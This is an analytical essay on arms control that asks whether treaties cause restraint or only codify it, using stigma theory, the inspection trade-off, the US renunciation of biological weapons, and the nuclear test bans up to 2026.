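
### Stigma

Realists and institutionalists both assume that states know what they want and calculate how to get it. Constructivist scholars study how those wants form. Finnemore and Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe "strategic social construction", in which people deliberately try to change what others prefer and how they see themselves. Campaigners do this when they persuade governments that no civilised army uses gas. The process is still rational, because the campaigners plan their moves carefully.

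*Stigma* is the loss of standing a state suffers for having or using a weapon that others consider illegitimate. A legal ban can create or deepen stigma by setting one weapon apart from others. Governments that care about their standing then avoid the weapon or deny having it. Officers stop training with it, and after a generation few officials would think of proposing it. Richard Price made this argument about chemical weapons. He argued that neither their cruelty nor their limited military value fully explains why states came to treat them as a special case, and that early legal bans contributed. Nina Tannenwald argued that a similar taboo helps explain why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, even against enemies that could not have answered in kind.

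Tannenwald's case also shows why a stigma against a weapon is not clear evidence that treaties cause restraint. The taboo on using nuclear weapons developed even though the United States had joined no treaty that banned their use outright. Revulsion at gas likewise followed its use in the First World War, before governments wrote the Geneva Protocol. A treaty may therefore codify an existing stigma, just as it may codify an existing policy.

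Denial is also ambiguous evidence of stigma, because a government that hides its chemical weapons may feel the stigma or may only fear sanctions and air strikes. Records of private meetings would be more convincing if they showed officials rejecting a useful weapon because of how it would make their country look. Another sign would be restraint by *holdouts*, the states that stay outside a treaty most others have joined, because stigma can affect governments that have promised nothing.

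### When inspection is itself a danger

If assurance is so valuable, it is odd that states so rarely sign agreements that provide it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere. But those inspectors would also see where the bases are, how full the depots are and who guards the president, so inspection intrusive enough to prove compliance may expose the state to attack.

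In their model, state B might arm in secret while state A watches, and A can respond with war or an arms race of its own. In any short period, B's attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of later payoffs, B will keep the agreement if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict under the agreement, which is also the most A can offer B as a reward. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, since A withdraws the reward either when it detects the attempt or when B reveals the finished weapon. The right side is B's expected gain.

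If S is 20, G is 60, k is 2 and λ is 0.2, A must detect at least 37.5 percent of failed attempts. If B's engineers improve and λ rises to 0.3 while the other values stay the same, A must detect about 71 percent. Monitoring must therefore be closest where a state could arm quickly, where the weapon would matter most, or where it looks like something civilian.

This sets a minimum for openness. There is also a maximum, beyond which A would learn so much about B's weaknesses that it would rather attack or race ahead than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection system will satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether B was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. A would see any cheating at once, so B would gain nothing that it could not have had without an agreement. Downs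 and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result because a cheater in their model has a full period of advantage before anyone reacts.

Iraq after the 1991 war is their starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had hidden the programmes and also handled his personal security. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

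Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the United States could have satisfied itself that Saddam had disarmed, and the 2003 war would not have happened. That conclusion is too strong, because Washington was already trying to overthrow Saddam and proof that he had disarmed might not have been enough.

The years between the world wars allow a cleaner comparison, because the same governments negotiated over several kinds of weapon. They agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the shipyards, but reached no agreement on armies and aircraft. Civilian factories could soon have produced bombers, and only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and one minister feared that foreigners would discover the "bareness of the cupboard".

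Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off, as they did in the INF talks. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, it asked for access to a single Soviet production plant, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than they would endanger the country. Coe and Vaynman think that neutral inspectors, better satellites and more open societies could help in other cases, though neutral inspectors would help only if their organisation were kept free of spies.

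These cases show that governments worried about the trade-off, but not that a treaty would have followed each time without that worry. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal, and often they are not.

The trade-off also affects which treaties exist to be studied. Many cover only what rivals can already see, as the naval treaties and SALT I did. In those cases the parties' own spies and satellites supplied most of the information, so any restraint the treaties caused must have come mainly from something other than information, most likely reciprocity. A state that accepts intrusive inspection either values the assurance highly or has few secrets to protect.

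### What each account predicts

Keohane and Martin admit that researchers will rarely, if ever, find institutions that vary while everything else stays the same. They suggest looking for times when underlying conditions changed quickly but the institution did not. The most useful times to study an arms treaty are when a weapon becomes more attractive to a member, or when the treaty ends but the rivalry continues.

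An early decision to give up a weapon is consistent with every account, so its date helps mainly when records also show whether the government attached conditions. Statistical comparisons of members and non-members can also mislead. If stigma restrains both groups, they will differ little, and an effective treaty will look ineffective.

| Evidence | The treaty only codifies | Information and reciprocity | Domestic law and agencies | Stigma |
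|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the decision | Before the treaty, whatever rivals do | The wish may come early, but restraint waits for the rival's commitment | May come early; the treaty's effect comes later | May come early; the weapon loses standing over years |
| Behaviour against the counterfactual | No difference | Less arming than if each side had feared the other | Less arming once a later government wants the weapon | Less arming even where the weapon would be useful |
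| Conduct after joining | Earlier trends continue | Restraint rises and falls with inspection and with others' compliance | Attempts to revive a programme meet legal and budgetary obstacles | Officials stop proposing the weapon; violators hide it |
| Conduct of holdouts | Follows their own interests | Changes only if members' restraint makes them safer | Little change | They too avoid the weapon or make excuses for it |
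| Statistical comparison | The gap between members and others disappears once motives are taken into account | A gap remains, widest between rivals that can monitor each other | A gap remains, widest where courts and legislatures are independent | The gap may be small, because non-members hold back too |
| Conduct after exit | Exit itself changes nothing | Rivals soon resume arming | Arming resumes slowly, while laws and agencies remain | Restraint continues for as long as the stigma does |

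## Dating the decision: the renunciation of biological weapons

If a government gives up a weapon before anyone has drafted a treaty against it, the text of the treaty did not cause that decision. Comparing dates is therefore an easy first test of whether a treaty only codified restraint. But an early decision is consistent with every account of what treaties do, so it helps to know when officials took up the question, what other governments had proposed by then, and what reasons the officials gave one another in private. We can find this out for the American renunciation of biological weapons because the US government has declassified much of the record.

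### From a British proposal to a treaty

Britain proposed a ban before the United States had begun to reconsider its own weapons. In July 1968, according to *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie, 2007), the British disarmament minister Fred Mulley suggested to the disarmament committee in Geneva that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. In August he submitted a working paper calling for a new convention. Nixon became president in January 1969.

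The American review began in the Pentagon. On 30 April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wrote to Kissinger that he was increasingly worried about the chemical and biological programmes and expected the administration to face criticism from inquiries in Congress. Four weeks later, in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969), Kissinger ordered a study of the threat, the usefulness of the weapons and the American position on arms control, including whether to ratify the Geneva Protocol.

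| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July and August 1968 | Britain proposes a separate ban on biological weapons |
| 28 May 1969 | Kissinger orders the American review |
| 10 July 1969 | Britain tables a draft convention, which it revises on 26 August |
| 19 September 1969 | The Soviet Union and its allies propose banning chemical and biological weapons together |
| 25 November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons |
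| 14 February 1970 | The White House extends the renunciation to toxins |
| 30 March 1971 | The Soviet Union accepts a ban that leaves out chemical weapons |
| 5 August 1971 | Washington and Moscow table identical drafts |
| 10 April 1972 | The convention opens for signature |
| 26 March 1975 | The convention enters into force |

For sixteen months after Nixon's announcement, Moscow was the main obstacle to a treaty. Its representative in Geneva had called a separate ban on biological weapons unacceptable, saying it would put off a ban on chemical weapons indefinitely and might even speed up the chemical arms race. After the Soviet Union dropped this objection, the two governments agreed on a text in only about four months.

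### The case for codification

The officials who reviewed the American programme found little in it worth keeping. In a summary for a meeting on 30 October 1969, the staff of the National Security Council, where the president and senior officials discuss foreign and defence policy, judged that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Germs take time to make anyone ill, and nobody could reliably predict or confine their effects. In an all-out nuclear war, the weapons would probably be redundant.

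Biological weapons did not look useful for deterrence either. The United States might never identify the attacker, and biological retaliation would come too late to achieve much. Incapacitating germs, which are meant to sicken people without killing them, might help only against a poorly equipped enemy that could not retaliate, and only if the United States used them first.

The staff considered keeping a full arsenal, keeping only incapacitating germs, or continuing research for both attack and defence. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, preferred research for defence alone. The full council talked mainly about chemical weapons when it met on 18 November, according to the document summaries in the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. This suggests that few of those present wanted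 to argue for keeping biological weapons.

The United States also had little to give up. The review's findings are in the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969). Research spending had fallen from $39 million in fiscal year 1964 to about $30 million. The arsenal included no missiles for delivering germs and only eight spray devices for aircraft. Biological agents decay, and the Pentagon had stopped replacing them in August while it waited for a decision. A treaty that ended this programme had very little depth, judged by the trend before signature.

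I find no better evidence for codification than what Nixon decided about chemical weapons on the same day.

The same officials had reviewed the chemical and biological arsenals together, and they saw a use for nerve gas. The Soviet Union had a large stockpile, and American retaliation with nerve gas would force Soviet troops to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing too. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States kept its chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, and gave up only their first use. It renounced biological weapons completely, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return.

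Nixon took the same approach to the Geneva Protocol. He was ready to accept its limits on weapons he did not plan to use first, but not on tear gas or herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. He agreed to send the protocol to the Senate with a statement that it covered neither, although his officials knew that many governments thought it covered tear gas.

The order of decisions within the review also suggests codification, because the treaty position followed from the weapons policy. The council's staff noted that the United States could support the British draft only if it first limited itself to defensive research. In August, the White House had written to Richard McCarthy, a critic in Congress, that it supported the draft's aim but could not decide on the text until the review was complete.

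Britain was also proposing to ban weapons it said it did not have, and the text became easier to sign as negotiations went on. The British draft would have banned research aimed at producing the weapons. It would also have let a state that believed it was under biological attack complain to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without waiting for the Security Council. The final convention contains neither provision.

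### What the treaty debate contributed

Nixon decided to renounce biological weapons before there was a convention to sign, but the British proposal for one was already sixteen months old, and the Geneva Protocol was 44 years old. Either could have influenced him.

The low military value of germs cannot by itself explain why the programme ended in 1969. Germs were just as slow and unpredictable in 1966, when the defence secretary wrote that a credible ability to use chemical and biological weapons could deter an enemy from using them. Either the drawbacks of keeping the programme had grown since then, or something had made officials look at it more closely.

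Domestic events explain part of the decision. In March 1968 nerve gas from an army test killed thousands of sheep in Utah. In July 1969 the press reported a leak at an American base on Okinawa that had injured 24 people, and the following month the Senate voted 91 to 0 for tighter controls on chemical and biological weapons. But both accidents involved chemical weapons, and the United States kept its chemical arsenal. The accidents probably explain why the administration held a review, but they do little to explain why the review went against biological weapons.

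Diplomacy also played some part, by putting pressure on the timetable and adding to the agenda. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed new arms control proposals in Geneva and at the United Nations among four causes of controversy over American policy. According to the U.S. Department of State, Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if Washington did not settle its position. The minutes of the 30 October meeting, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (National Security Council, 1969), show that senior officials told the drafters to add the British draft as a separate issue for decision.

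They may also have affected the substance of the decision. The council's staff wrote that the political costs of a full biological arsenal would be unacceptable, but did not explain where those costs came from. They were more specific about incapacitating chemicals, noting that most nations would probably consider first use of these contrary to the Geneva Protocol. The United States had not ratified the protocol, but its officials still counted it as a reason for restraint. Presumably they thought about germs in a similar way, since the protocol covers those as well.

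A government will give up a weapon with almost no military value to avoid even modest political damage. The United States would probably have closed the programme without the British draft, because no agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs wanted even a partial offensive capability. The draft more likely influenced when Nixon made the decision and how publicly he announced it. The publicity could matter later, because a public renunciation makes a programme harder for a president to reopen than a quiet closure does.

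Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, are a harder case for codification. They act like chemicals, so the objection that germs work too slowly does not apply to all of them. Nixon's announcement left their status unclear. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against chemical and biological weapons, wrote a paper for Kissinger called "What Policy for Toxins?", according to the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970*. The archive's page on the *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates the paper to January 1970, a month before the White House gave up toxins as well.

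That timing is consistent with Meselson having influenced the decision but doesn't prove it, because officials were already dealing with press reports of a disagreement over toxins. They also had a practical reason to give toxins up. A plant that makes bacterial toxins looks much like one that makes germ weapons, so keeping such a plant would have made the November announcement hard to believe. If this was the reason, Nixon's public promise was already restricting his government two years before the treaty.

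The Geneva Protocol eventually had an effect of its own. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee disliked Nixon's exception for tear gas and herbicides, and held up both the protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention. In December 1974 the Ford administration offered to give up the first use of herbicides in war, except around American bases, and to restrict tear gas. American troops had left Vietnam by then, so the concession was a small one. Still, to get a treaty ratified, Ford gave up something Nixon had insisted on keeping.

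### What the convention added

Nixon's decision bound no other government. Canada, Sweden and Britain responded by stating that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any. The convention turned these announcements and Nixon's into obligations, and offered the same terms to every other country. France and China, which had stayed out in 1972, joined in 1984. However, most members had no programme to abandon, so the number of members is weak evidence of how much restraint the convention caused.

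Article IV of the convention also required each party to prohibit and prevent, through domestic law, the development, production and possession of the weapons on its territory. Britain passed a Biological Weapons Act in 1974. The United States did not make violations a federal crime until 1990, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. A president alone can undo a memorandum but not a statute. France, as noted earlier, passed a similar law without joining the convention, so the treaty was not the only route to such a law.

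The convention's wording also gave people a standard for judging work its drafters had not foreseen. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported on three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse, because it feared such bombs were for sale. Pentagon experts had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to see how easily terrorists could do the same, and had run it with harmless substitutes. The Pentagon also planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax, which Russian scientists had already created, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

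The Bush administration maintained that all of this was defensive and lawful, though some Clinton administration officials had worried that the bomb was not. The convention allows germs and toxins for protective purposes, but its ban on weapons and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" contains no such exception. The CIA could argue that it had designed its model for study, but critics could reply that a bomb is designed for hostile purposes whoever builds it, and that other countries would use the same excuse.

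There would have been much less to argue about under Nixon's memorandum alone, because it expressly allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where this was necessary to develop a defence. In this respect the convention set a stricter standard than the decision it is supposed to have codified. It gave officials grounds to object, but the bomb and the factory went ahead, and there is little sign that the convention stopped the work.

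### The Soviet programme and the missing inspectors

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and ratified it, but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. After the Cold War, President Yeltsin admitted that the offensive programme had continued throughout, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*.

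For the Soviet Union, the convention neither codified restraint nor caused it. It also failed to screen out states that intended to cheat, because signing had almost no downside for them. Someone who knew only that Moscow had changed its position in March 1971 and signed a year later might have wrongly concluded that it had lost interest in the weapons.

The lack of inspections is also evidence that the treaty codified a decision the United States had already made. American officials admitted in 1969 that they knew much less about Soviet biological weapons than about Soviet chemical ones. According to the State Department's history of the convention, they argued at Geneva that many states would be reluctant to give up chemical weapons without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. Yet they accepted a biological ban without that assurance. A government can accept such a ban if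 it means to give up the weapon whether or not its rival does.

An unverified ban does little to reassure a government that would hold back only if its rival did. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that assumption, but Soviet leaders were unlikely to accept them in 1972 and may have wanted the weapons regardless.

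Governments have tried several times to add verification to the convention. In 1991 the parties asked a group of experts to examine possible measures, and in 1994 they began work on a legally binding instrument. The United States rejected the resulting draft in July 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats but could expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. This is a version of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Talks on verification resumed in 2023 in the current working group. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. By late 2026 the parties had not agreed on any verification system.

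### Whether the decision would have lasted

The dates show that the American government had decided to give up biological weapons before Moscow was willing to discuss a separate ban, but they cannot show whether later governments would have kept to that decision without a treaty. By the 1980s there were reasons to reconsider it: genetic engineering had raised the possibility of more effective germ weapons, Washington was publicly accusing Moscow of violating the convention, and President Reagan was rearming. Yet the United States did not resume its offensive programme.

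Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison. The United States was producing no lethal chemical agents in 1969 either, but no treaty prevented it from resuming production, which it did in 1987 with shells that mix two less toxic chemicals in flight to form nerve gas. The renunciation of biological weapons, which a treaty did cover, survived.

That is weak evidence of the convention's effect, because the two halts were different from the beginning. In 1969, officials thought chemical weapons useful and already planned to resume production once the new shells were ready. They had no such plans for biological weapons. Better evidence would have to come from the records of the 1980s. If officials proposed reviving the biological programme and their lawyers stopped them, the convention caused restraint. If nobody raised the idea, the explanation could be stigma, or that the generals still saw no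 use for the weapons.

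## Estimating what would have happened otherwise: the nuclear test bans

Nuclear tests can be counted, unlike the germ weapons that the United States might have built without the Biological Weapons Convention. Most tests shake the ground or release radioactive particles that other countries can detect, and the main testing governments have since published lists. Between 1955 and 1996 the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) tested without restriction, halted under moratoria, accepted a treaty banning some tests, and then signed one banning all of them. Comparing these periods gives a rough idea of what each government would have done without a treaty.

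### A moratorium that failed and a treaty that held

On 1 November 1958 the United States stopped testing on the understanding that the Soviet Union would too, and Britain joined them. No treaty bound them. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume, but it didn't do so then. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of very large explosions in the atmosphere. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later and in the atmosphere the following April. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963.

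The counts below come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, which draws on Swedish defence research and official lists. The atmospheric figures include a few underwater explosions.

| Year | US, atmosphere | US, underground | Soviet Union, atmosphere | Soviet Union, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 17 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 1956 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
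| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |

The Soviet Union carried out all 58 of its 1961 atmospheric explosions in the last four months of the year. A series that large takes a long time to prepare, so the Soviet Union was probably preparing during the moratorium. In 1962 there were 178 nuclear explosions worldwide, the most in any year of testing. From 1964 onwards, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union exploded a nuclear device in the atmosphere, but the United States carried out 683 more explosions underground and the Soviet Union 494.

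### Did the 1963 treaty ban only what states could replace?

Underground tests replaced atmospheric ones almost one for one. The two countries carried out 454 tests in the eight years before 1963 and 471 in the eight years after.

| | 1955–1962 | 1964–1971 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all tests | 251 | 338 |
| Soviet Union, all tests | 203 | 133 |
| Both countries, atmosphere | 364 | 0 |
| Both countries, underground | 90 | 471 |

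If the treaty was meant to slow the development of nuclear weapons, these figures make it look like a failure. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' campaign, points out that the governments kept testing underground so that they could go on developing new weapons. Part of the shift underground had also begun before the treaty. In 1962 the United States carried out 57 of its 96 tests underground. The Soviet Union carried out no tests in 1963, but both countries tested in series with long gaps between them, so a few quiet months before the signing don't show that Moscow had given up atmospheric testing.

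The events of 1961 and 1962 are the best reason to think that the treaty did more than record this shift. Within sixteen months of the moratorium's collapse, the two countries had set off 175 explosions in the atmosphere. The United States had carried out 22 underground tests before the moratorium, so it knew how to test that way, and fallout already alarmed the public. It still went back to the atmosphere in 1962, once the Soviet Union had done so. Under the treaty neither went back, through nearly three more decades of Cold War. (France and China, which stayed outside, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980.)

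But the moratorium and the treaty differed in scope as well as legal status. The moratorium covered all tests, while the treaty let governments keep testing underground. A moratorium on atmospheric tests alone might have lasted as long as the treaty. President Kennedy in effect offered one in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The treaty replaced his offer less than two months later, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted.

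The treaty probably constrained the Soviet Union more than the United States. Before 1964 the Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests, and it didn't reach twenty in a year until 1971. Its total fell by about a third between the two periods in the table, while the American total rose by about a third. The Soviet figures overstate weapons testing because they include explosions for purposes such as digging and mining. NTI, an American nuclear security group, counts 116 of these over the whole nuclear era. The Soviet Union had also just finished a very large series of tests and may have wanted a pause even without the treaty.

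The treaty's effect therefore varied by practice. It did little to slow weapons development, at least on the American side, but it probably did a good deal to keep tests out of the air. Atmospheric tests had caused the largest collective dose of uncontrolled radiation to date, according to La Radioactivité's *Testing Nuclear Weapons*. The two countries averaged about 45 of these tests a year over the eight years up to 1962, which included the moratorium. Without the treaty the number would probably have fallen, since the United States was already moving its tests underground, but it is hard to believe that both countries would have stopped immediately and permanently.

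Many underground tests still vented radioactive material into the air, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

### A halt that came before the treaty

There is a weaker case that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 stopped any testing. The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, Britain on 26 November 1991 and the United States on 23 September 1992, all before negotiations on the treaty began in 1994.

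Each government had its own reasons for stopping. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and in August 1991 it lost its main test site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where it had conducted 456 tests, according to The Korea Times. *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* dates the start of the formal Soviet moratorium to January 1991, while a similar table from the Acronym Institute, *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, dates it to October. Both dates come after the last Soviet test.

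Britain had carried out all its nuclear tests since 1962 jointly with the United States in Nevada, so it lost its test site when the Americans stopped testing. The fact that Britain has not tested since is therefore weak evidence of any treaty's effect.

In the United States, Congress made the decision by attaching a testing provision to a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992 despite objecting to the provision. The law halted tests for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 more, mainly to check safety and reliability, and banned all testing after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. It also required the president to produce a plan for achieving a comprehensive ban by the same deadline. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993 and conducted none of the 15 permitted tests.

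This law complicates the story that the halt came first and the treaty codified it. Congress was thinking about a treaty four years before one existed, and members who hoped for a worldwide ban had more reason to accept a permanent end to American tests. But the American prohibition would have taken effect even if the negotiations had failed, because it depended on whether other countries tested, not on whether they signed a treaty.

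The prohibition lasted only until May 1998, when tests by India and Pakistan met the law's condition for lifting it. The United States still did not resume testing, so something other than the 1992 law restrained it from then on.

Other governments also wanted the treaty enough to bargain for it. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend that treaty indefinitely on the basis of a commitment to finish the test ban by 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups. A nuclear power that resumed testing in 1995 or 1996 would have risked this bargain. The prospect of a treaty may therefore have helped to keep the halt going before there was a text to sign.

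On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty, which received 48 of the 67 votes needed for ratification. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small explosions and that the United States might one day need tests to be sure its warheads worked. No US test followed under any later president. If the prospect of ratification had been all that held the United States back, the vote should have led to new tests, or at least to preparations for them.

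Britain ratified the treaty in 1998 and Russia in 2000. For the next 23 years the three countries had different legal commitments but behaved the same way. This suggests that the legal difference mattered little, but the comparison is flawed, since Russia may have refrained from testing partly because the United States did, and Britain could hardly have tested without American help.

### Ten tests in thirty years

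Nuclear testing had already fallen before the treaty opened for signature in 1996, from 57 tests worldwide in 1984 to 28 in 1989, eight in 1992 and one in 1993. Supporters of the treaty often compare the more than 2,000 tests before 1996 with the fewer than a dozen since, which credits the treaty with that earlier fall. The figures themselves are correct. *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists ten tests since the treaty opened, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed it.

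Any estimate of how many tests the treaty prevented depends almost entirely on what one assumes governments would have done without it. The table gives three possibilities for the United States, Russia and Britain over the thirty years from 1997 to 2026.

| What the three countries do without the treaty | Tests the treaty prevented |
|---|---|
| They test at the average rate of the 1980s, about 34 a year | About 1,000 |
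| Only the United States tests, at its 1992 rate of six a year | 180 |
| All three continue the halts they began by 1992 | None |

A figure of 1,000 would be plausible only if the Cold War had continued. None of the three countries tested between 1993 and 1996, so extrapolating the trend at signature gives zero tests. By the measure that Downs and colleagues suggest, the treaty therefore had no depth for them.

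That trend is a poor guide to what would have happened over thirty years, though, because countries have resumed testing after earlier halts. The moratorium of 1958 lasted 34 months. The Soviet Union stopped on its own in August 1985, hoping that the United States would follow. The United States kept testing, with 14 tests in 1986, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 and carried out 23 tests that year. A British halt from 1965 to 1974 lasted much longer, probably because Britain had less need to test. If the treaty has prevented any tests by these countries, it has done so by making the halt of the 1990s last longer than the earlier ones.

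Other factors could also have made the halt in testing last. The end of the Cold War removed much of the demand for new warheads, which is probably the best explanation for why the halt began. It explains less well why the halt has continued, because testing has not resumed even though relations have become much worse. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without an agreed successor (Hilotin 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*).

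Simulation is another possible cause. The United States now studies its warheads with supercomputers, powerful lasers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. These methods reduce the need for nuclear tests, but the treaty may be partly responsible for them. When Clinton committed the United States to a complete ban in 1995, he made a strong programme of this kind one of his conditions. A government that expects to give up testing has reason to fund a substitute, which then makes testing easier to give up.

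Cost may have mattered to Russia, whose economy collapsed in the 1990s, but it explains little about why the United States stopped testing, since the United States has spent billions of dollars a year on the alternative.

Perhaps the most serious rival explanation is that a halt benefits the countries with the most test data. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45. The specialists Losey (2025) consulted in *Experts* agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. On this view, the United States refrains because it is ahead. But it stays ahead only if China and Russia also refrain, so a treaty could still be useful for getting them to accept a halt, even if the United States wants one for entirely selfish reasons.

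China's decision to stop testing is harder to explain this way, because it had far less data when it stopped in July 1996. Its final test was the last acknowledged by any of the five countries the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

### The dispute since 2023

In November 2023 Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Moscow said it wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified the treaty. It also promised not to test as long as the United States refrained (Comănescu 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). A month later Russia completed the last of its 32 stations and laboratories in the treaty's monitoring network. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Russia still sends their data to Vienna (Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение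 к ядерным испытаниям»*).

Russia withdrew its ratification but remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations and continued not to test. This is some evidence that ratification had not been what stopped it from testing. A government impatient to test is unlikely to have finished building stations that could detect its own tests.

In October 2025 President Trump put the American halt in doubt by saying he had directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing warheads, and that it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant missiles, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary didn't make clear what he meant. A year later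 Washington had still not said whether it would resume explosive tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

In September 2026 the United States set off a large underground explosion in Nevada, using chemical explosives rather than a nuclear device. The NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, said the purpose was to get better at detecting small nuclear tests. Engineers placed the explosives in a large cavity about 300 metres down, because a cavity weakens the seismic waves and a country might use one to hide a test.

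American officials suspect that other countries have tested secretly. AP reports that the State Department has voiced concerns about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019, and that Trump accused both countries of testing. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Russia and China deny the accusations. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to international organisations in Vienna, complained that the Americans had offered no evidence, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026).

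According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), no independent body has confirmed the allegations, and the seismic data on the 2020 event are inconclusive. The disagreement is about very small explosions. The five recognised nuclear powers all understand the treaty to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however weak, but the monitoring network may miss the weakest tests or fail to distinguish them from chemical blasts and earthquakes.

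As of late November 2026, none of the five had openly tested since 1996, and nobody outside the accusing government had established that any of them had tested in secret. If China did test in 2020, the treaty failed to prevent it, though the halt may still have limited what China did. A country that has to keep its tests small enough that rivals might miss them learns less than it would from unrestricted testing.

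### What a treaty can do before it enters into force

The treaty has 188 signatures, but its full legal obligations bind no state because nine of the required ratifications are missing. The United States and Russia are obliged only, as signatories, not to defeat its object and purpose. In September 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers stated jointly that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and the UN Security Council took note of this statement in resolution 2310. Neither the Senate's vote nor Russia's revocation ended this duty, since both governments remained signatories.

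The treaty's clearest effect is its monitoring network. Governments have completed more than 90 percent of the 337 planned stations and laboratories, and they probably would not have built a worldwide system open to all signatories without a treaty to define its purpose. Floyd says the network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere. The United States and Russia would have watched each other with their own instruments anyway, so the network probably adds most for states without such instruments and in disputes where neither side trusts the other's data.

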